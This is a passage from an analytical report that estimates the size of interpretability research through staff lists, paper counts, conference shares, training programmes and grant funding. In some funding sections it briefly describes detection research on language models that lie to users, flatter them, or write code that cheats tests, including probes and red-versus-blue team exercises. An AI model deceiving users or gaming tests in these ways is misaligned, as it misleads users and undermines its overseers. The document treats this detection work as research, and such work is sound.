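Olah, one of the field's founders, worked at OpenAI before leaving for Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI has continued to do interpretability research. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "some interpretability efforts". He runs a rival company and gave no numbers, so his statement confirms that the teams existed but is weak evidence that they were small.

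OpenAI had at least one interpretability researcher in 2025, Leo Gao, who is on Arb Research's list. McAleese counted 15 technical safety researchers at the company, so it had no more than 15 interpretability researchers if that total is right, but the total may well be too low.

There is even less evidence about Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. None of them is among the ten organisations that McAleese labels as interpretability, and Amodei mentions none of them when he names companies with interpretability work. They may still employ interpretability researchers. Ben complained that McAleese had missed many Chinese groups, and a researcher at any of these companies could be studying model internals under another job title.

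Data on hiring and departures can't show how many interpretability staff the companies employ. In August 2025, Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported figures from the venture firm SignalFire, which compared how fast companies were gaining and losing engineers.

| Company | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 |
| Meta | 2.07 |
| Google | 1.17 |

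All four companies were growing, but the ratios don't show by how much. A company that hires 268 engineers and loses 100 has the same ratio as one that hires 67 and loses 25, but the first gains 168 people and the second 42. The figures also cover engineers of every kind. Mint names two people whom Meta hired from Anthropic that summer, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, but does not indicate that either worked on interpretability.

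### Counting authors instead

A second method uses the names on published papers, so it doesn't depend on companies announcing their team sizes. An outsider can count the different people who signed a company's interpretability papers in a given year and compare that number with the contributors listed in its model reports, the long documents that often accompany a new model. In principle, this count could start with the circuits research of 2020, before any of the headcounts above. The comparison would give the right ratio of interpretability to capabilities staff only if both lists included the same proportion of the people doing the work.

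Anthropic's April 2024 notes allow a small test of the first half of the method because they include both signed items and the team's actual size.

| Items in the April 2024 notes | Names signed | People not already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| How results improve with more computing power | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| How the team trains sparse autoencoders | 5 | 1 | 10 |
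| Five items on other topics | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Research by other groups | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 13 |

The team actually had 17 people. No single item listed more than five of them. The signatures on all the items add up to 29, but they belong to 13 different people, about three-quarters of the team if all 13 were members. That is a fairly good result, but these documents were unusually favourable because they covered nine subjects in one month, including a job notice and a reading list. A year with one big paper and one small one could give a very different proportion, so multiplying every author count by 17/13 would not give a reliable staff estimate.

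Outside co-authors, by contrast, inflate the count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by Sharkey and colleagues, is an extreme case. Of the first 21 people on its author list, three were at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and six at Apollo Research. The other ten were spread across universities, nonprofits and smaller organisations. Crediting the whole paper to one of the companies would overstate the size of its team several times over. Using stated affiliations solves most of this problem, but they go out of date. Heimersheim, for example, is listed at Apollo Research but has changed employers twice since.

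Temporary researchers are harder to classify. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a note on sparse autoencoders under the heading of the Anthropic Fellows Program, with three authors and a separately credited editor. The fellows' work is interpretability research, so a measure of effort should probably include it, but a count of permanent staff should exclude the fellows. The same difficulty arises at DeepMind whenever Nanda publishes with a student he mentors.

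When staff numbers are estimated from author lists, courtesy authorship is likely to distort the growth rate as well as the totals. Papers may list managers, founders or the engineers who built shared software, even if they spent little time on the research. In a company's first years, when a few dozen people share most of the work, a generous author list can include much of the staff. As the company grows and jobs become more specialised, the list may stay the same length while the number of full-time interpretability researchers multiplies.

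Some staff barely appear in papers. Anthropic included several results in its April 2024 notes because the team was unlikely to write papers about them. DeepMind warned applicants for its applied group that some of the work would involve details of its Gemini models that they couldn't publish. This unpublished work will increase as a company uses interpretability more in its products, so a count of paper authors could fall even as the team grows.

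Contributor lists for model reports have different faults. A company may credit only the researchers and engineers who trained the model, or it may also include people who arranged the computing power, tested for safety, handled legal questions or prepared the launch. If Anthropic had credited its entire staff in September 2026, the list would have had 5,300 names, while a list of only technical employees would have had about 2,970. Neither number would measure capabilities work. A company can also credit a wider range of people from one report to the next, which lengthens the list without any hiring.

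The two lists can also overlap. A member of Anthropic's group for more readable architectures, or an engineer who ran probes on a model before its release, might sign an interpretability paper and also be listed as a contributor to the model. Including them in both totals counts them twice. Splitting them fairly would require knowing how they spent their time, which neither list records.

These errors don't reliably cancel. Outside co-authors make interpretability staffing look larger, unpublished work makes it look smaller, and broad contributor lists make capabilities staffing look larger. Each effect can change from year to year, so a ratio built from the two lists could change a lot while staffing stayed the same.

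Author lists are more useful for setting a minimum. After removing former employees, fellows and people from other organisations, an outsider is left with people who worked at the company and did at least some interpretability. For Anthropic in April 2024, this would have given a minimum of 13, close to the true figure of 17. The method would be most useful for OpenAI, where the only minimum so far is one named researcher.

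## Papers, university groups and training programmes

Analysts can also estimate how many people do interpretability research from published papers, which include academics whom lists of organisations leave out. They find the relevant papers using search terms or a classifier (a program that sorts papers by topic), then count the papers and their distinct authors in each year. Dividing the number of interpretability papers by the number of all AI papers from the same source gives interpretability's share of published research. This approximates its share of the workforce only if interpretability researchers publish about as often as other AI researchers.

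*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers on arXiv to a larger number of authors. ArXiv is a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The analysis splits each paper equally among its authors, so four people who write two papers together get half a paper each. Under this method, the total can rise only if more people publish or if the average author produces more.

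If interpretability resembles the rest of computer science, growth in papers is a fair guide to growth in authors. It is a poorer guide to growth in full-time effort, because new authors average fewer papers than established ones and many researchers publish only briefly. A master's student who helps with one paper counts as one author, even if she contributed only a few weeks of work.

### How much the search term matters

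For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for exact phrases. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | 311 to 1 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 | 142 to 1 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 | 85 to 1 |

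Searches find almost 2,000 papers on "explainable AI" in 2024, with growth of 45% a year, and 23 on "mechanistic interpretability", with growth of 177% a year. Despite its slower growth rate, explainable AI added 689 papers in 2024, thirty times mechanistic interpretability's total for that year.

The figure of 23 is far too low as a measure of the narrow field, because the database leaves out blogs and forums and the search misses papers that never use the phrase. Searches can also return irrelevant papers. "Mechanistic" is a common word in biology, physics and engineering, and when Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were not about the internals of AI models. One combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. Even the Web of Science numbers are slightly inconsistent. The article reports 24 results for the phrase on 17 April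 2025, but its yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, counts interpretability papers on arXiv by year. Its compiler first searched for "interpretability" alone, but dropped that search because it returned so many general machine learning papers. The replacement covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. It found roughly 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025, growth of about 81% a year over the five years. This is one of the few measures with a usable value for 2020, when none of the organisations on McAleese's interpretability list existed.

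If a full-time researcher accounts for one to three papers a year after sharing credit with co-authors, the 657 papers represent about 220 to 660 FTEs. The estimate from the lists of organisations was 150 to 250 for the autumn of 2025. A higher figure is unsurprising because the paper search includes probing and covers academics everywhere, but the one-to-three range is a guess and the result depends directly on it. Paper counts are more useful for estimating growth rates, which don't depend on this guess as long as output per researcher stays about the same.

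### The share of conference papers

Much of the leading work in AI appears at a few annual conferences, which publish their accepted papers in full and so provide a clear total for calculating each topic's share. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers accepted at five of these conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used a program to extract key phrases from the titles and author-supplied keywords, and to merge different wordings of the same topic. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

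| Year | Accepted papers | Mechanistic interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The number of mechanistic interpretability papers grew nearly eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while the conferences grew by 63%. Interpretability research mostly studies language models, and papers with "language model" among their key phrases grew more slowly, from 944 to 3,720. There were 73 such papers for every one on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and 37 in 2025. These ratios don't compare capabilities work with interpretability work, since many papers about language models don't try to make them more capable and some are themselves interpretability papers.

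Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, based partly on a rule for spotting topics about to take off. Of the 71 topics the rule flagged using data up to 2022, only 19 went on to at least triple. It missed "interpretability" itself, which later reached 4.4 times its 2022 count, because the word had been in use too long to qualify as new.

### Classifiers in place of keywords

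*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used an early alternative to plain keyword counts. CSET analysts took search terms from three documents about safety research and the papers those documents cited. They left out phrases such as "distributional shift" because they are also used in many other areas of machine learning. They used the remaining terms to find clusters of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. CSET notes that people sometimes call interpretability "explainability", so the brief's interpretability category is closer to a broad count than a narrow one.

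CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), later trained a classifier to find AI safety articles in a much larger collection. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that it had to write its own definition because the subject has no authoritative journal and no agreed boundary. The definition is deliberately very broad. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and growth of 312% over that period. Interpretability's share must be smaller than that 2%, unless a lot of interpretability research falls outside even ETO's definition.

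ETO's newer edition, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It counts 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The earlier edition put the American share at 30% of 45,000, or about 13,500. A later six-year window in a growing field shouldn't contain fewer American articles, so the classifier or the records of authors' employers probably changed, and it would be a mistake to join the two editions into one trend.

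*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly sorted the public safety papers of three leading companies by topic. Methods for collecting and using human feedback made up 39%, so mechanistic interpretability, a separate category, made up at most 61%. The institute corrected its first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. Readers cannot easily notice such omissions from a list of papers.

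The most recent large count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts, into AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. The model then assigned each safety paper a single topic. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, and to 8.3% at the two conferences already held in 2026.

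Interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers over the whole period, or 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all accepted papers. (The arXiv search also found 657 papers for 2025 alone, but this is a coincidence.) In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Explainable AI has its own class here, so this total is closer to a narrow count of interpretability papers than CSET's was.

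If interpretability also made up 28% of the 744 safety papers in 2025, that would be about 210 papers at three conferences, or 1.7% of all accepted papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword search found 100 at five conferences. The two studies agree within about 1% on how many papers the three shared conferences accepted that year, so the difference comes from which papers they count as interpretability. A language model can recognise an abstract about circuits inside a network even if the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" never appears in it. It can also include too many papers, and the study's compilers warn that the boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

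The classifier identified 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third. Hiring can't easily explain this jump, since none of the lists of researchers shows the field nearly quadrupling in a year. Many of the additional authors had presumably moved from nearby topics, and some may have started to describe familiar work as safety research. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so it can't distinguish a new description from a change of subject.

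### Workshops

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in July 2024. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, which seems right, since people had been doing the research for years. The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

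The conferences hosting these workshops were also growing quickly. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, an unofficial tally, lists 9,653 submissions for 2024. That figure is consistent with the 27.5% acceptance rate and "over 2600" papers in the fact sheet from ICML (2024). For 2026, Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a research group's announcement, gives 23,918 submissions. The table's other conference figures come from NeurIPS (2025) and ICML (2026).

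| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the main conference | 9,653 | 21,575 | 23,918 |
| People at the conference, including online | 9,095 | about 26,400 | about 22,800 |
| People at the interpretability workshop | – | over 600 | – |

The 600 workshop attendees were about 2.3% of everyone registered for NeurIPS 2025, several times the 0.5% share of papers that carried the mechanistic interpretability label that year. They were also two to four times as numerous as the full-time researchers that the lists suggest. Attending a workshop takes little commitment, and a doctoral student in computer vision who comes for one afternoon counts as much as a member of Anthropic's team, so the figure mostly measures interest.

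Workshop submissions are also a poor measure of growth without a comparison to conference submissions. Submissions to ICML rose by 148% between 2024 and 2026, so submissions to the interpretability workshop could have doubled and still fallen relative to the conference's.

An analyst also cannot simply add workshop papers to conference papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work that ICML had already accepted and work under review at NeurIPS, so one project could appear in three counts in a single year. The organisers also define the subject broadly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed any paper that used the internal states of neural networks to understand them, with "an expansive view" of what would help the field, which means probing belongs in the count.

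### University groups

McAleese's interpretability category includes two university groups, but others are easy to find. Max Tegmark, who leads one of the two, opened the 2024 meeting of a New England workshop series on mechanistic interpretability. The schedule lists Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who has no row in McAleese's data, as the opening keynote speaker (NEMI, 2024).

Heidelberg University isn't on McAleese's list either. It announced that Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak's paper on a fast interpretability method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, was a spotlight at ICML 2026, among the top 2.2% of submissions.

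The classifier study gives a rough idea of how much safety work comes from researchers like these. Its compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and for 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026. The linked share fell from 56% to 16%, even though the number of linked papers rose thirtyfold. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

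These figures cover all safety topics, but they support the objection that Ben, the CHAI researcher, made to McAleese's count. If interpretability follows the same pattern, a list of safety organisations omits a larger share of the field each year, and growth rates based on it are too low. The omitted share is smaller when measured in full-time work than in papers, because many authors outside these organisations probably write one safety paper and then return to their usual subject.

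Ben's complaint about missing Chinese groups also looks plausible. ETO counts 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Carnegie Mellon University, 588 at Tsinghua University, 494 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 452 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Annual output grew by 365% at Chinese organisations over the period, compared with 66% at American ones, even though ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. ETO's broad definition of safety includes much work unrelated to interpretability, so the ranking can help locate missing researchers but can't be used to count them.

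### Training programmes

New researchers often enter the field through fellowships that pair them with an experienced mentor. The mentoring programme MATS has led 48 safety papers since 2019, the most of any organisation in the classifier study's count. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, has led 46, and Google DeepMind has led 42.

The counting rules favour MATS somewhat. A fellowship gets credit as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, whereas a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work. If a doctoral student spends a summer at MATS, publishes the result and thanks the programme, the paper can count for MATS and not for her university. When any affiliation counts, the companies lead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Their researchers often co-author or supervise projects that other people lead, so staff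 lists miss much of the companies' contribution to training.

A training programme's total intake overstates how much it adds to the interpretability workforce. The research phase of the summer 2024 MATS cohort lasted ten weeks, about a fifth of a year, so five fellows who spent it on interpretability would add roughly one FTE to the year's total but five people to a headcount. Mechanistic interpretability was also only one of the cohort's four areas. The others were governance, tests of what models can do, and methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check.

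Over several years, what fellows do after the programme matters more than how many start. One member of the 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which has only two people on McAleese's list, so a single fellow can make a visible difference to a group that small. A fellow who returns to an interpretability doctorate she had already begun may improve her skills, but she does not increase the number of people in the field.

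### Work that papers miss or misplace

Companies keep some research private and publish other work outside conferences. Anthropic has the largest interpretability team on McAleese's list, but it appears on fewer conference safety papers of any kind than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One likely reason is that Anthropic releases a lot of its interpretability work on its own website, including the informal notes that gave its team size in 2024. The classifier study also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its compilers describe as a large part of safety research. They present their results as a measure of how far AI safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a census of the safety field.

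A count also gives every paper the same weight, although the Dallas experiment took a team at a frontier company and a student might produce a small follow-up in a month. Weighting papers by citations would introduce other problems, because citations measure attention and depend heavily on a paper's age. In ETO's data, safety articles with an American author average 48 citations and those with an Indian author 13. Indian output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, so more of it is recent and has had little time to attract citations. Citations would likewise understate the strength of a young field like mechanistic interpretability compared with an established one.

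Some papers are both interpretability and capabilities work. For example, researchers might trace how a model answers a question, find that a tenth of the network plays no part, and remove it so that the model runs faster. The classifier has to label this paper as either AI safety or general capabilities, and will probably label it as capabilities if the abstract begins with the speed gain. A keyword search could count it as both. If such papers become more common, the measured gap between the two kinds of work could change because of how researchers write their abstracts.

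## Grants, public programmes and venture capital for interpretability

Interpretability researchers at universities, nonprofits and start-ups depend on foundations, governments and investors for money. Foundations and governments usually announce a total for AI safety or alignment without saying how much of it is for interpretability. Investors announce exact sums for companies that specialise in interpretability, but those companies also spend money on products. The amounts below date from 2025 and 2026, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate since 2020.

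### Foundations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table gives estimates from an informal mid-2026 tally of AI safety funders.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
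| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

These figures are rough. The $400 million comes from 226 public grants, so it leaves out anything Coefficient gave without publishing it. The 2026 column is mostly projection. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled that increase to cover the whole year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety.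 Coefficient reportedly gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so giving that much to AI safety alone in 2026 would be a very large change. Some money may appear twice because these funders sometimes give through one another.

These totals cover policy research, training programmes, tests of what models can do and other work as well as interpretability. Applying interpretability's 20% share of the technical safety staff on McAleese's list to Coefficient's 2025 grants gives $80 million, which looks much too high for interpretability, even allowing for academics missing from the list. Anthropic and Goodfire, which don't rely on grants, employ 69 of the 122 interpretability staff he lists. Divided among the other 53, $80 million would come to about $1.5 million each in a single year.

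A narrow estimate of interpretability funding has to start from individual grants that are clearly for that purpose. In April 2025, for example, Coefficient recommended $743,500 to Stanford University for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an automatically compiled copy of an entry in Coefficient's grant database. If a doctoral student costs a university $100,000 a year, the grant would pay for about seven students for a year.

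That one grant is about 0.2% of the $400 million. This percentage is not a reliable estimate of interpretability's share, because some of the other 225 grants may also have paid for interpretability. The grant does show that at least $743,500 went to interpretability in 2025.

General-support grants are the main obstacle to a more accurate total for interpretability funding. When a funder supports a whole organisation, the organisation's staff decide how much goes to each line of research, and the grant's title may not mention interpretability. The nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It has published research on interpretability, red-teaming and how models withstand attacks. FAR.AI planned to use the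 money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and run more events. The new research it highlighted was on robustness, deception and formal arguments that a system is safe.

A broad count of interpretability funding could include some of that $30 million, but a narrow count should include only the salaries and computing costs of FAR.AI's interpretability researchers. Adding the $30 million to Coefficient's $400 million would count Coefficient's contribution to the $30 million twice.

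### The topics Open Philanthropy preferred

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The smallest might pay for a researcher's use of commercial models, and the largest might fund a new organisation.

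Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas, including eight it was especially eager to fund and three for which it set a high bar. Seven of the 21 were under the heading "Model transparency", more than under any other heading, but only one of them was among the eight it was especially eager to fund, compared with four of the five areas on attacking and defending models.

The last column of the table applies the same narrow and wide definitions as the counts of people.

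| Area under "Model transparency" | Funder's mark | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Narrow or wide, depending on the project |
| Activation monitoring | None | Wide, because it relies on probes |
| Finding feature representations | None | Narrow |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Narrow |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Narrow |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Probably neither |
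| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Wide |

White-box techniques use access to a model's internals, while black-box techniques use only its inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy starred applications of white-box techniques because it had seen few cases in which interpretability beat the black-box alternatives. Its detailed guide to the 21 areas (Open Philanthropy, 2025) gave the example of researchers who tried to make a model less biased by adjusting features found with a sparse autoencoder, which worked no better than carefully wording the prompt. Applicants therefore had to compare their methods with the strongest black-box ones. Someone proposing to make a model more honest by editing its internal activity would have to check whether asking it to be honest, or training it further on honest answers, worked as well. The funder was also interested in research on why current methods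 fail at such tasks.

Under "Finding feature representations", Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders. It called them a significant breakthrough but listed problems that had persisted as researchers improved them. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that seem to matter, may miss features that are active most of the time, and sometimes split one general concept into many very specific ones. Proposals for modified versions were eligible, but Open Philanthropy noted that many researchers were already working on these and was more likely to fund methods that differed substantially.

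Toy models are simplified networks, usually very small, that researchers study because large models are so hard to analyse. A team might train a tiny network on one mathematical task, work out its whole algorithm, and then use it to test tools meant for larger networks. Benchmarks would help because interpretability researchers disagree about how to measure progress and what evidence is enough to support a claim about a model's internals. A benchmark could consist of networks with known algorithms, so that anyone could check whether a new method recovers them.

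Open Philanthropy did not star activation monitoring either. This research trains probes to detect when a model is about to lie or write code that cheats a test. Open Philanthropy cited several such experiments but knew of none that had proved useful for realistic oversight.

The funder was strictest about research on more transparent architectures, meaning models designed to be easier to interpret. It wrote that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise good proposals. Applicants had to aim for a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small open model. Although this funder ranked the topic low, Anthropic was setting up a group for this kind of work in 2024.

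"Externalizing reasoning" is the least obvious case in the table. Researchers in this area would train small models that can do very little unless they write out their reasoning in words. People could then read that reasoning instead of examining the network's internals. White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour, a starred area outside "Model transparency", presents the opposite difficulty. Researchers use a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. They examine the internals but don't try to explain them, and the funder grouped this work with approaches that could make models trustworthy without anyone fully understanding them.

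The marks allow a rough estimate of the funding for transparency research. An even split of $40 million among all 21 areas would give the seven transparency areas about $13 million, while an even split among the eight starred areas would give the only starred transparency area $5 million. The real figure could be outside this range, since grants depend on who applies and the funder expected its priorities to change. The funder also cautioned that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well.

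Individual projects would typically run for six months to two years, so much of the money promised in 2025 would pay for work in 2026 or 2027. The total promised is therefore not a figure for yearly spending.

### Schmidt Sciences' call for interpretability research

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a call for proposals specifically on interpretability in 2026. Applicants could request $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, with a deadline of 26 May, according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. The foundation called it a pilot and said that signs of progress could lead to "a significantly larger investment". The foundation did not give a total budget or number of awards. For illustration, ten two-year projects would receive $3 million to $10 million in total, or $1.5 million to $5 million a year.

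Although the call's name suggests a wider scope, Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. It defined deception broadly, to include flattery, misplaced confidence and omitting facts the user needs. The call's central case is a contradiction between what a model tells a user and what it represents internally as true. For example, a model might tell a patient that two drugs are safe together while its internal activity indicates otherwise. A successful method would detect the mismatch even if nobody could easily check the answer.

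One funding call with "interpretability" in its title excluded research on a better training objective for sparse autoencoders unless applicants also tested whether it improved monitoring or steering. It also excluded general tools for auditing models unless they had an explicit connection to deception. Much of mechanistic interpretability could therefore be ineligible. Training probes to detect lies would fit the call well, although a strict, narrow count of interpretability researchers excludes people who do this work.

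As in Open Philanthropy's call, new methods had to beat alternatives that don't use a model's internals. The foundation would also fund negative results showing where ordinary training consistently works better. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red and blue teams, in which blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance. This is harder than the usual test, in which researchers choose a behaviour and then look for traces of it inside the model.

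The demand for practical results resembles Nanda's move at Google DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. If other funders also demand practical results, the number of grants that meet a narrow definition of interpretability could fall while total interpretability funding rises.

The two calls also reached people outside AI safety organisations. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from experts who had barely thought about its topics. The University of California, Santa Cruz sent the Schmidt notice to all its science faculty and researchers in March 2026 (UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026)). A grant to a biologist or physicist would add to interpretability spending, but the recipient wouldn't appear on McAleese's list.

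Schmidt Sciences had a second, broader call open at the same time, on the science of trustworthy AI. It offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, so the largest could be five times the largest in the interpretability call. Some interpretability research was also eligible for this money, which a total based only on the interpretability call would leave out.

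### The United States government

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan presented poor understanding of AI models as a practical obstacle for the armed forces. It argued, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake.

The plan recommended a technology programme on interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the US military, would lead the programme, working with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The recommendation did not specify a funding amount. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the programme and a promise to include the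 three subjects in the government's next research strategy. The plan also called for "AI Hackathons", which Breaking Defense described as open invitations to outside experts.

The programme followed slowly. DARPA and its partners held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June they announced the resulting plan in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Starting that summer, a nonprofit would run a forum of universities, companies and government bodies, and the forum would choose and pay for university research. The companies would mainly contribute expertise and access to their models and computing power.

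DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes projects that would each cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or possibly more, and last up to a year, with "several" awards annually. Because the projects are short, these amounts are close to yearly spending, unlike those of most grants. But the document was a request for information and did not commit DARPA to funding any projects. About ten months after the Action Plan, DARPA was still asking universities what they could do and which of the three subjects interested them most.

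If "several" means six, the programme would spend $4.5 million to $18 million a year. An equal division among the three subjects would give interpretability $1.5 million to $6 million of that. Even this might overstate the interpretability work, because DARPA's definition includes projects that both the narrow and wide counts would exclude.

DARPA set five challenges under interpretability. The first, which is close to mechanistic interpretability, is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. This requires interventions like the Texas-for-California swap in the Dallas experiment. The second is to find the causes of failures that appear after a long series of steps, which DARPA specifies must be done without access to the model's internals. The third is to build automated systems that explain a model's behaviour to different kinds of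 user and keep checking that the explanations are true. The fourth is to work out how an operator could trace what led an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions over many steps, to a particular sequence of actions.

The fifth challenge is about how to evaluate AI systems that carry out scientific research, including in fields where they know more than human experts. It has little to do with interpretability, and part of its stated purpose is to make such systems better at research, which is closer to capabilities work. Of the five challenges, the first clearly belongs in a narrow count, the third and fourth might, depending on the project, and the second and fifth do not.

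DARPA justified the programme by arguing that private industry underfunds national security problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. DARPA has an incentive to make this argument when it seeks funding, but the argument is plausible for problems such as certifying a model for military use, which has few buyers and unusually strict standards. It is less convincing for interpretability in general, since investors have paid a lot for a stake in one interpretability company.

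Other DARPA programmes fund research on explanations but not on the inner workings of neural networks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes one that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions by explicit logical steps. Applicants had to show that their systems' results could be explained logically. CLARA could count as interpretability funding under a broad definition, because it funds systems designed to be understandable, but not under a narrow one.

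### The United Kingdom's Alignment Project

In the summer of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund began with £15 million for work on alignment, control and interpretability. It later grew to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries.

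The institute offered up to £1 million per project, but most grants must have been smaller, since spending the entire £27 million on the 60 grants would give an average of £450,000.

Interpretability is one of at least eleven research priorities listed in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, which range from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science and benchmark design. An equal split among eleven would give interpretability five or six of the 60 projects and about £2.5 million, though there is no particular reason to expect an equal split. Interpretability could have received more because it is an established field with many potential applicants, or less because the long list of theoretical subjects suggests that the institute wanted to attract people from other fields.

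The Alignment Project combines government, company and philanthropic money. The UK AI Security Institute lists backers that include government bodies in Canada and Australia, as well as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund. A tally of government, philanthropic and company spending on interpretability would have to assign each contribution to only one of the three categories to avoid double counting.

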